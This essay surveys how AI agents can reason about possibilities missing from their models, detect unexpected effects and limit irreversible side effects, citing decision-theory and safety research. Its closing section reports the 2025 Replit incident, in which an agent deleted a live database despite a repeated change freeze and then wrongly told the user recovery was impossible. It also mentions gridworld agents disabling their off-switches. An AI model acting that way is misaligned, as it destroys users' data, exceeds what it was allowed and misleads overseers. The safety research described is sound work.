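*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that however much detail a designer adds, an agent that is part of the world it acts on can never have a complete model of that world. The agent is smaller than its environment, so it can't store an accurate and fully detailed model of it, whereas someone playing a video game is outside the game and could, in principle, hold all of it in mind. A complete model would also have to include the agent itself, and that part alone would be as big as the whole agent.

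The database agent's own queries slow the database down, so a complete model of the database would have to predict what the agent will do. People also react to predictions. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders read the map and deliberately build something different.

The guarantees from Bengio and colleagues and from Cohen and Hutter hold only if the agent assigns the true model a nonzero prior probability. Otherwise, according to *Embedded Agency*, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be uncalibrated, and it may be wrong about what causes what.

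Even when all of its hypotheses are wrong, the agent is still guaranteed to predict almost as well as the best of them. Suppose a program scores predictions by log loss, the sum of −ln(*p*) over all observations, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. If one of the agent's hypotheses started with a probability of 1/1,000, the agent's total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9, however long the agent runs. But this guarantee doesn't help the agent predict table locks if none of its hypotheses includes them.

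The argument implies that designers should expect some gaps in an agent's model and give the agent a way to deal with them. It doesn't show that the agent must overlook any particular failure, because even a small model can include locks and leave out irrelevant details such as the colour of the server room.

### Why zero stays at zero

A table lock with a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 5,000 adds 5 to the expected loss. If the agent assigns the lock a probability of zero, the lock adds nothing, even with a loss of 5 million. Designers therefore can't make an agent careful about an outcome by raising the loss assigned to it if the agent assigns it a probability of zero.

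Evidence can't raise a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, but it can greatly raise a tiny positive one. If the agent gives "billing reads the column" a probability of 0.0001 and then sees evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if the statement is true as if it is false, its belief rises to about 0.5.

The agent may observe something that all of its hypotheses rule out. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the agent needs another way to update its beliefs.

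### Making room for a new possibility

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) build the set of possible states from the acts and consequences the agent is aware of. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences produce four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, and if it discovers a third act instead, there are eight.

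One rule keeps the relative probabilities of old possibilities the same when new ones appear. Suppose the agent gives "all programs work" a probability of 0.90, "a program fails" 0.08 and "the database refuses the drop" 0.02. An engineer then mentions that a drop can lock the table, and the agent gives this new outcome a probability of 0.10. The other three share the remaining 0.90 in their old proportions, so they become 0.81, 0.072 and 0.018. The ordinary Bayesian rule covers the opposite case, in which a possibility is ruled out and its probability is shared among the rest in proportion to their existing probabilities.

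The rule also covers links that people had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but it didn't occur to them that the bowls could spread it. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the link had a probability of zero, much like the billing failure that the documentation seems to rule out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed for discoveries that also rule out some old possibilities.

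Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict how probable the new event is, and they point out that Bayesian theory doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but the agent still lacks the figure it most needs. If a lock has a loss of 50, a probability of 0.10 adds 5 to the expected loss of the drop, while a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.5.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality doesn't generally require keeping the old ratios. In one of their examples, someone's partner claims to be working late but goes into the house of that person's best friend. The person becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party. This possibility makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, although the person had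 already been aware of both.

The same thing can happen to the database agent. Suppose it starts with a 0.10 probability that billing reads the fax column. If the column is dropped, billing fails with probability 0.9 if it reads the column, and by coincidence with probability 0.01 if it doesn't. The agent drops the column and billing fails, so the agent raises its estimate that billing reads the column to 0.91. The agent then learns that a drop can lock the table, which stops billing in 30% of cases whether or not billing reads the column. When it recalculates with this information, its estimate falls to 0.25.

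A defender of the rule can split this into two steps: the agent first adds locks as a possibility, then revises the odds. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial because no new evidence prompts it. It seems less artificial for a program that keeps its records. The program can add locks to the beliefs it held before the failure, keep the old ratios among those beliefs, and then repeat the update, which gives the figure of 0.25.

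### Possibilities without a name

So far, someone has always told the agent about the new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) ask in *Beyond Uncertainty* how an agent can reason about possibilities it is not yet aware of. An agent has no control over what it is unaware of, so each discovery comes as a surprise. Yet agents apparently learn which situations are more likely to surprise them. For example, a database agent may have worked on one system for years and just gained access to a newly acquired company's system. It could reasonably expect more surprises from the new system, without being able to name any.

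The obvious way to allow for unforeseen failures is to include a catch-all outcome, "something else". Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to assign it a probability. In their work on belief revision, Steele and Stefánsson do without a catch-all and treat growing awareness as replacing the old set of possibilities with a new one. De Canson replies to such views in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that the case against catch-alls fails and that ordinary Bayesian theory can handle growing awareness. On this account, a person who becomes aware of something gets better at telling possibilities apart.

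The choice affects how much probability the agent can assign to a lock when the engineer mentions one. If the agent already had a catch-all with a probability of 0.01 that covered locks, it can assign a lock at most 0.01 until it gets further evidence. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, it can assign any share. A catch-all keeps an agent from overreacting to each new idea, but only if someone chose its probability sensibly.

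Karni and Vierø (2014) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. In the extended theory, such a person has a belief about how likely a discovery is and assigns a value to the unknown consequence, even though that consequence may not exist.

### The cobra bounty and the sunrise ritual

An agent with a false model may or may not find out, depending on what it does. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study this using structural causal models. Their agent doesn't know which causal model is true. In each period, it sets some variables, observes others and updates its beliefs. It values an action *a*, given its beliefs μ, as follows:

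VAL(a, μ) = E[utility now + δ · (best value next period, given what *a* reveals)]

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. The agent can therefore choose an action with a worse immediate result if it expects to learn something useful. Bayes' rule can't be applied to evidence that the agent thought impossible, so Halpern and colleagues also specify what the agent would believe after seeing any such evidence.

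The paper's first example is a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor expects people to hunt wild snakes, but people also breed cobras to collect the money, and many escape. In the paper's version, the snake population is 0, 1 or 2. The governor's utility is minus twice the population, and a further 1 is subtracted if there are hunters to pay.

| | No bounty | Bounty, as the governor expects | Bounty, in reality |
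|---|---|---|---|
| People hunt snakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| People breed snakes | No | Not considered | Yes |
| Snake population | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Governor's utility | −2 | −1 | −5 |

The governor's model can't explain a population of 2. The governor therefore abandons it, adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty.

The second example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes a vindictive god would otherwise stop the sun from rising. The tribe assigns a value of 9 to a day with the ritual and a sunrise, and expects a day without the ritual to be worth 0. The sun rises every morning, as both the tribe's model and the true model predict. The tribe could find out which model is right only by skipping the ritual, which it sees no reason to do.

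Halpern and colleagues define a steady state as a combination of beliefs and an action that meets two conditions:

- The action has the highest value, given the beliefs.
- Nothing that can really happen after the action would change the beliefs.

The ritual meets both conditions, so the tribe will perform it forever, whereas the bounty meets only the first. A software agent could get stuck in the same way as the tribe if it restarts a server every night because it believes the server would otherwise crash. The server never crashes, and the agent never learns whether the restarts are necessary.

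Whether an agent keeps taking a harmful action also depends on what it observes. The governor learned the truth because the snake population was visible. If the governor had seen only whether people were hunting, paying the bounty would have been a steady state, with a real utility of −5 in every period, because both the false model and the true one predict that people will hunt. An agent that sees only its own tool's success message is in a similar position when it breaks something in another system.

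Halpern and colleagues prove that when nothing is random, an agent reaches a steady state as long as it considers the true model possible. Each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models, so the changes must eventually stop. With randomness, the agent may never settle if it does not consider the true model possible.

In one example, an agent chooses between "left" and "right". It believes that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but it doesn't know which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing "right", it succeeds about half the time, which it takes as evidence that "left" is better. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 1.8 million in favour of "left". The agent switches, but "left" also succeeds about half the time, so it eventually switches back. Because no single result is impossible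 under either model, the agent never rejects both, and it keeps switching endlessly, as *Embedded Agency* warns.

The theory doesn't explain where a better model comes from. The governor finds the correct one because Halpern and colleagues wrote it into the governor's response to surprise. They interpret this response as an analyst's description of how the person will behave, not as something the person has in mind beforehand. A software agent would need a method of inventing new explanations, and its first explanation might be wrong.

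They also describe an agent that knows its models may be incomplete:

VAL\*(a) = ξ(a) · v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (value of *a* if nothing unforeseeable happens)

ξ(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that action *a* leads to something that none of its models can explain, and v\* is its guess at the value of such a discovery. Halpern and colleagues mostly consider discoveries worth making, the prospect of which encourages the agent to explore when its familiar options are poor. For an agent about to delete data, v\* should probably be negative.

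### Estimating the chance of something new

The agent can estimate the chance of a surprise from its own record. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

P(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of kinds observed once. Suppose the agent has records of 500 dropped columns. In 430 cases nothing went wrong, in 40 the database refused, and in 25 a program failed. The other five each had a result that occurred only once: a locked table, a full disk, a broken search index, a stalled backup and a flood of error emails. The estimated chance that the next drop produces something new is 5/500, or 1%.

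To see why this works, suppose one of the 500 records is removed at random. The chance that no record like it remains is exactly 5/500, because this happens only if the removed record is one of the five. The next drop relates to the 500 existing records in much the same way as the removed record relates to the other 499, so the chance that it is unlike any of them is also about 5/500.

The agent can make separate estimates for different settings. If 50 drops on the newly acquired company's database produced six results that each occurred only once, the estimate there is 12%. Steele and Stefánsson observe that some situations are more surprising than others, and the agent can use these estimates to quantify the difference.

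The method assumes that the next drop is drawn from the same mix of cases as the earlier ones. Someone must also decide which results count as the same kind, since treating every distinct error message as a new kind would raise the estimate. Failures that nobody noticed aren't counted. The estimate is rough because there are so few one-off results, and chance could easily have produced two or eight instead of five.

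The estimate doesn't measure how bad the new event would be, because it uses only counts. Suppose dropping a column is worth 1.5 if nothing unforeseeable happens, and ξ is 0.01. The drop is then worthwhile only if v\* is above −148.5. The five one-off results give some guidance. If their losses averaged 10, the agent might conclude that v\* is about −10 and drop the column.

But 500 drops without a disaster, like clean simulation runs, can't rule out a disaster that is too rare to have occurred yet but bad enough to outweigh the gain.

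### Comparing results with expectations

An agent that can't predict a failure may still notice it afterwards by comparing what happened with what it expected. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) tests several ways of doing this in two simulated worlds. In Marsworld, an agent has to switch on beacons or light fires and flares, any of which may later go out. In Blockscraft, it has to build a tower of ten blocks while other agents sometimes take blocks away. The experiments count one unit against the agent each time it checks something outside its view.

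In the first experiment, the agent couldn't check its goal at the end. Across 1,000 random scenarios in each world, agents that made no checks, or checked only the latest action's effects, missed most of their goals. They treated their goals as achieved when the effects of earlier actions had since been undone. An agent that tracked the combined effects of all its past actions achieved every goal. So did one that checked everything it had ever seen, but its checks took much more effort.

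In the second experiment, every agent could check at the end whether it had reached its goal and continue if it had not, and all of them eventually succeeded. The table shows the average cost of their checks as a share of the highest possible cost.

| What the agent checked before the end | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| Latest action only | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| Combined effects, at every action | 9.6% | 20.4% |
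| Combined effects, about a fifth as often | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Combined effects, about a twentieth as often | 7.3% | 8.1% |

Checking less often saved resources up to a point. Agents that checked too rarely often concluded prematurely that they had finished, and had to make more checks at the end.

An agent that checks whether its past actions had the expected effects can detect damage that doesn't yet threaten its goal. *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents* (Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila) gives the example of a rover that starts with 10 units of fuel and uses between 0.9 and 1.1 per move. After three moves it should have between 6.7 and 7.3 units left, but it needs only 1.1 to complete its plan. If it has 5, it can still finish, but something is probably wrong with the rover.

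Researchers ran 200 trials in each of two numeric versions of Marsworld and Blockscraft. In Marsworld, agents that checked only past effects failed in 27% of trials because they attempted actions whose preconditions no longer held. Agents that checked only the preconditions of coming actions never failed, but they used more fuel because they noticed damage late. In Blockscraft, another agent sometimes put unwanted blocks in the first agent's store. Agents that checked only the preconditions of coming actions eventually overfilled the store and failed in about 70% of trials. Agents that checked both never failed in either world. All of these agents were told which quantities to track, so the results don't show that they could detect damage that those quantities didn't capture.

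### Correcting the description of an action

An agent can also correct its description of an action that had unexpected effects. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) describes a BDI agent that records, after every action, how its beliefs changed and whether the change matched the action's description. Once recent failures reach a set threshold, the agent writes a new description based on recent outcomes and uses a planner to repair its plans.

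In the paper's example, a robot patrols four waypoints. Something blocks the path from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1, and the robot keeps ending up at waypoint 3. After four failures, it revises its description of "move from 0 to 1" to give waypoint 3 as the result. The planner then adds a move from 3 to 1.

If the failures had different outcomes, the agent gives recent ones more weight. Suppose the two oldest of four failures ended at waypoint 3, and the two latest left the robot where it was. The weights, from oldest to latest, are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so "ends at waypoint 3" scores 3 and "nothing changes" scores 7. The agent adopts "nothing changes" as the new description.

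The researchers tested the repair in simulation with five waypoints and a move that had started to lead to the wrong place. When each of the possible extra routes had a 10% chance of being available, the agent repaired its plan in three of ten runs. When the chance was 60% or more, it succeeded in nine or ten of the ten runs. The robot's sensors were perfect in these tests, and the agent could describe every failure in terms it already had. The log records changes in the agent's beliefs, so it could not record a locked table unless the agent already had a way to represent locks.

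### When learning comes too late

A robot that ends up at the wrong waypoint can drive on to the right one, but a database agent with the same threshold of four failures would destroy data in four columns before it changed its description of the drop. With a threshold of one, the new description would protect the other columns, but the agent would still permanently lose the fax numbers in the first.

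The failure often appears well after the action has finished. If billing reads the column only at the end of the month, the agent records the drop as a success and may repeat it for weeks. If a company runs 50 copies of the agent, all of them could make the same mistake before the first failure appears. Stopping the agents at that point may not undo the harm, just as withdrawing the bounty in the cobra example could not stop the escaped snakes from breeding.

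For irreversible actions, an agent needs protection that works before the first failure and doesn't require anyone to have foreseen that failure. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has some of this protection because it leaves any unprecedented event for its mentor to cause. Designers can also penalise an agent for changes its task doesn't require, even if no one can say what harm those changes would do.

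## Limiting side effects and irreversible changes

A side effect is a change that an agent's action causes but that is not part of the agent's task. An agent that generally avoids side effects might leave the fax column alone even if it does not know that a billing program exists.

### Conditions an agent must not disturb

An early proposal still relied on a list. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software robot with orders to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. To prevent this, they added two kinds of constraint to a classical planner:

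- **dont-disturb(C)**: no action may make C false if it was true at the start.
- **restore(C)**: the agent may make C false while it works, but it has to make C true again by the end.

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's request. If the user asks the agent to free disk space and the only way to do so is to delete documents that have no backup, the agent must refuse. A restore constraint applies only when it doesn't conflict with the request. For example, an agent that unpacks compressed files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the user asked for an unpacked file.

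Suppose a constraint requires every document to be on the disk or have a copy on tape. Before the planner adds "delete paper.tex" to its plan, it compares the effects of the deletion with the constraint and finds a conflict, because the file has no copy. It can then add a step that copies the file to tape first, or look for another way to free disk space. This check takes little computation.

Dont-disturb constraints cover only new damage. If a private file is already readable by everyone when the agent starts, the agent doesn't have to fix it. An agent can therefore satisfy any set of these constraints by doing nothing, so every such set is consistent.

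Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state, that its actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world. Somebody also has to name the conditions to protect, because a constraint about backups would not stop the agent from locking the customer table.

### Penalising lost options

Later methods replace the list with a general measure of change. The agent receives a reward for its task, minus a penalty for its impact on the world.

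Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the states that the agent can no longer reach. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and the maximum is over all the ways it could behave. If γ is 1, this is simply the highest chance of ever getting there. If γ is below 1, a state that takes longer to reach counts for less. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *s′*:

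d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The penalty d is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β · d, where the designer chooses β.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

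penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is then

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division expresses the penalty relative to what the agent could achieve by waiting, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Both penalties can be worked out by hand for a grid with two rows and three columns:

```
start   vase    goal
empty   empty   empty
```

The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.05 per move. The short route takes two moves and breaks the vase, for a reward of 0.90. The detour along the bottom row takes four moves, for a reward of 0.80. The task reward does not depend on the vase, so an agent without a side-effect penalty breaks it.

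A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of the vase. The vase is intact in five states, because the agent can't enter the vase's cell without breaking it, and broken in six. The agent can reach all 11 states from the start, but only six after it breaks the vase. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour has no penalty, because the agent can reverse every move.

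For AUP, suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 otherwise. Three are to reach the bottom left cell, the bottom right cell and the top middle cell. The fourth is to stand in the bottom middle cell while the vase is intact. Breaking the vase rules out only the fourth, so the penalty is 1 and the scaled penalty is 1/4.

| Route | Task reward only | With relative reachability (β = 0.5) | With AUP (λ = 0.67) |
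|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Around the vase | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Either penalty makes the detour the better route. The agent would still break the vase if β were below 0.22 or λ below 0.4.

Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals can be random. In one of their gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. The small grid suggests why so few can be enough. Suppose each function gives all 11 states random values and the agent can collect the value of the best state it can reach. The best state has an intact vase with probability 5/11, and breaking the vase makes that state unreachable. With five functions, the chance that breaking the vase lowers the attainable value for at least one is 1 − (6/11)⁵, or about 95%. But the scaled penalty would average only about 0.065, so λ would have to be much higher than with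 the hand-picked goals.

### The choice of baseline

A penalty also depends on the baseline, the state the designer compares the world with. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to stop changes caused by other people and natural processes. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't return the world to its starting state. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. A database agent with the same baseline might reverse a colleague's edits.

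A second option is the inaction baseline, the state of the world if the agent had never acted. The agent no longer has a reason to save the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

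The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Comparing against it penalises each change once, so the agent gains nothing by later undoing a rescue. But the comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, the files are still there one step later, and by midnight the deletion is part of the baseline. To catch the deletion, the agent has to simulate doing nothing for a while after each option and compare the results.

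Doing nothing can be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

The designer must also decide whether to penalise gains in the agent's abilities. Suppose someone will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does discourage it, because it penalises both gains and losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements people want.

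### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
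| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices, so the table is stronger evidence about baselines than about which measure is better. The planning agents also had perfect models of their worlds. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because it compared only one step ahead and missed the delayed shutdown.

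Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 300 in each gridworld and kept the one that did best on a safety score hidden from the agent. A company deploying an agent has no such score for harms it hasn't thought of.

In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger, randomly generated puzzles in which patterns grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. With only one randomly generated auxiliary reward function, the agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects. SafeLife is still a game with simple rules, and an agent can practise in it millions of times.

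Recent work adapts the idea to settings where nobody can compute Q-values for every state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP to agents that see only part of the state. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller language models, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a safe default. Their method raises λ after a harmful result and lowers it after a safe one. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of violations closely matched the chosen target. The method needs some harmful results to learn from, so it suits frequent, minor harms better than severe ones such as the loss of a database.

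*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the general measure with a check of whether an agent could undo a particular tool call. A person first records how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before a call runs, the program searches these records for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation that leaves a fee scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80.

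### What penalties block and what they miss

A penalty on change can prevent the agent from doing its job. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The reward for finishing, after the penalty, was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never finished. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking a vase on the way across a room with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the omelette requires broken eggs. With a well-chosen penalty weight β, a large task reward outweighs the penalty for the eggs, but a small saving of time doesn't outweigh the penalty for the vase. In some tasks the irreversible change is itself the goal, such as deleting customer data because the law requires it.

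POLAR can have a large effect on how well agents do ordinary work. Kang and colleagues tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. For four of the models, the average score on airline tasks rose by 0.11 to 0.18. However, the average score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, and one model's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The guard checks whether an action can be reversed, not whether the customer asked for it. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the guard prevented.

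Another objection is that the penalty depends on the chosen goals or features. If the grid example had only the first three auxiliary goals, breaking the vase would carry no penalty. Relative reachability doesn't need a list of goals, but it needs a description of the state. If that description omits the vase, the penalty won't reflect the damage. Counting all states equally is also a choice, and it ignores that people care far more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, but people would then again have to specify some of what matters.

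An action can cause harm without reducing what the agent can do later. After the four-minute lock on the customer table, the agent can still reach every database state it could reach before, though customers may have given up on their orders. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP and a related method protect the agent's own options. An agent that changes its colleagues' passwords but keeps its own can still do everything it could before, and could even change the passwords back, so it may incur almost no penalty while nobody else can work. The paper instead gives priority to a limit on harm to others and lets the agent pursue its objective within that limit, much as dont-disturb constraints override a request.

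Despite these objections, the penalties are useful because they can apply to damage that nobody listed, such as a broken vase. But an agent still needs to estimate the harm from damage that leaves its options intact.

### Undoing is also an action

Even when an action is called reversible, undoing it takes effort and may fail. Kang and colleagues describe the undoing steps that POLAR finds as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work. Tool labels offer even less assurance. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but under the standard these marks are only advisory hints.

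Willison (2022) quotes engineers of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, who found that a system may not return to its initial state after a rollback, and that testers often skip the rollback procedure. The engineers therefore roll the software back on purpose and test it again before each release.

In the disk-space example, moving a folder to the bin was worth +1.82. That figure assumed that restoring a folder always works and that the whole episode loses 4. If restoring fails 5% of the time and a failure loses the usual 200, the expected loss from binning a folder in use is 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 14. The bin is then worth

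0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 14 = +1.52

It is still a good choice, but if restoring fails half the time, the value is −1.18, worse than doing nothing. The break-even failure rate is about 30%. An agent that prefers reversible actions therefore needs evidence that the reversal works, and a test restore of an unimportant folder would provide some.

### Re-check, roll back or leave alone

An agent may come to doubt a belief after acting on it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AquaMend*, compare three responses for a robot that pours water between cups and suspects that one of its earlier measurements is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the belief is wrong, *L* the loss from leaving the error in place, *B* the loss from rolling back and *r* the loss from checking again. The expected losses are:

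- Leave alone: q · L
- Roll back now: B
- Re-check first: r + q · min(B, L)

When rolling back is better than living with a known error, re-checking beats an immediate rollback if

r < (1 − q) · B

The right side is the chance that the belief was correct, multiplied by the rollback the agent would avoid.

Suppose the database agent has added a British prefix to every phone number in a table and then finds an address in France. Leaving wrong numbers in place would incur a loss of 50, rolling back the change would incur a loss of 10, and checking would incur a loss of 1.

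| Chance the belief is wrong | Leave alone | Roll back | Re-check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The agent should leave the table alone when the chance is below 0.025, re-check when it is between 0.025 and 0.9, and roll back without re-checking when it is above 0.9.

*B* includes undoing every later action that relied on the belief, so it usually grows while the agent works. If the billing program has already sent messages to the new numbers, a rollback can't recall them. Liu and colleagues treat *B* as infinite when a correction would require undoing something irreversible. Re-checking then has an expected loss of r + q · L, which is *r* more than the expected loss from leaving the error alone. The check might have been worthwhile before the irreversible action. Afterwards, it can still reveal a false alarm, but if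 the error is real and unacceptable, the agent has to pass the problem to someone else.

These formulas assume that a check is conclusive, that beliefs fail independently and that their rollbacks don't overlap. When any of these assumptions doesn't hold, AquaMend looks one check ahead and isn't guaranteed to find the best plan.

In 32 simulated pouring scenarios, AquaMend recovered in 28, compared with 24 for restarting the whole task, and its average loss was 21.6% lower. Decision-theoretic troubleshooting, an older method that also weighs checks against repairs, recovered in 25 and had almost the same average loss as AquaMend (72.1 against AquaMend's 71.4). Without additional checks, AquaMend recovered in 21, but its loss was not significantly different from the full version's after correction for multiple comparisons. The results support selective recovery over restarting the whole task,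 but they don't show that AquaMend improves on the older method. Liu and colleagues built the scenarios themselves and didn't test a physical robot.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit misjudged both an action and the chance of undoing it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

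In an explanation reproduced by 80 Level, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database seemed empty, and that it had thought the command was safe because a tool reported "No changes detected". A language model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. In his posts of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had said Replit's rollback did not cover databases and every version of the data was gone. He then reported that "the rollback did work". SaaStr's later account also says the data came back, and adds that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which is consistent with Lemkin starting the rollback without the agent's help.

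SaaStr calls the agent's claim deception, but ignorance could also explain it. Both SaaStr and Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent lacked access to the relevant internal documentation. However, The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverted database changes.

An agent that calls recovery impossible gives it a probability of zero, so even an easy attempt looks pointless. Suppose the lost data is worth 1,000, an attempt loses 5 and the chance of success is only 10%. The expected value of trying is 0.10 × 1,000 − 5 = +95. The agent should have reported that it didn't know whether rollback covered the database, and looked for the documentation. A rollback has side effects too. According to Replit's guide, it discarded all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so a careful agent would first save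 a copy of the current state.

Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing more about these tools, he "would have challenged that". Masad announced better rollback, a planning mode that makes no changes, and separate databases for development and live use. SaaStr had not realised that its app used one database for both. With separate databases, Replit restricts the agent to the development one by default, so a command the agent misjudges as safe can't reach the live data.
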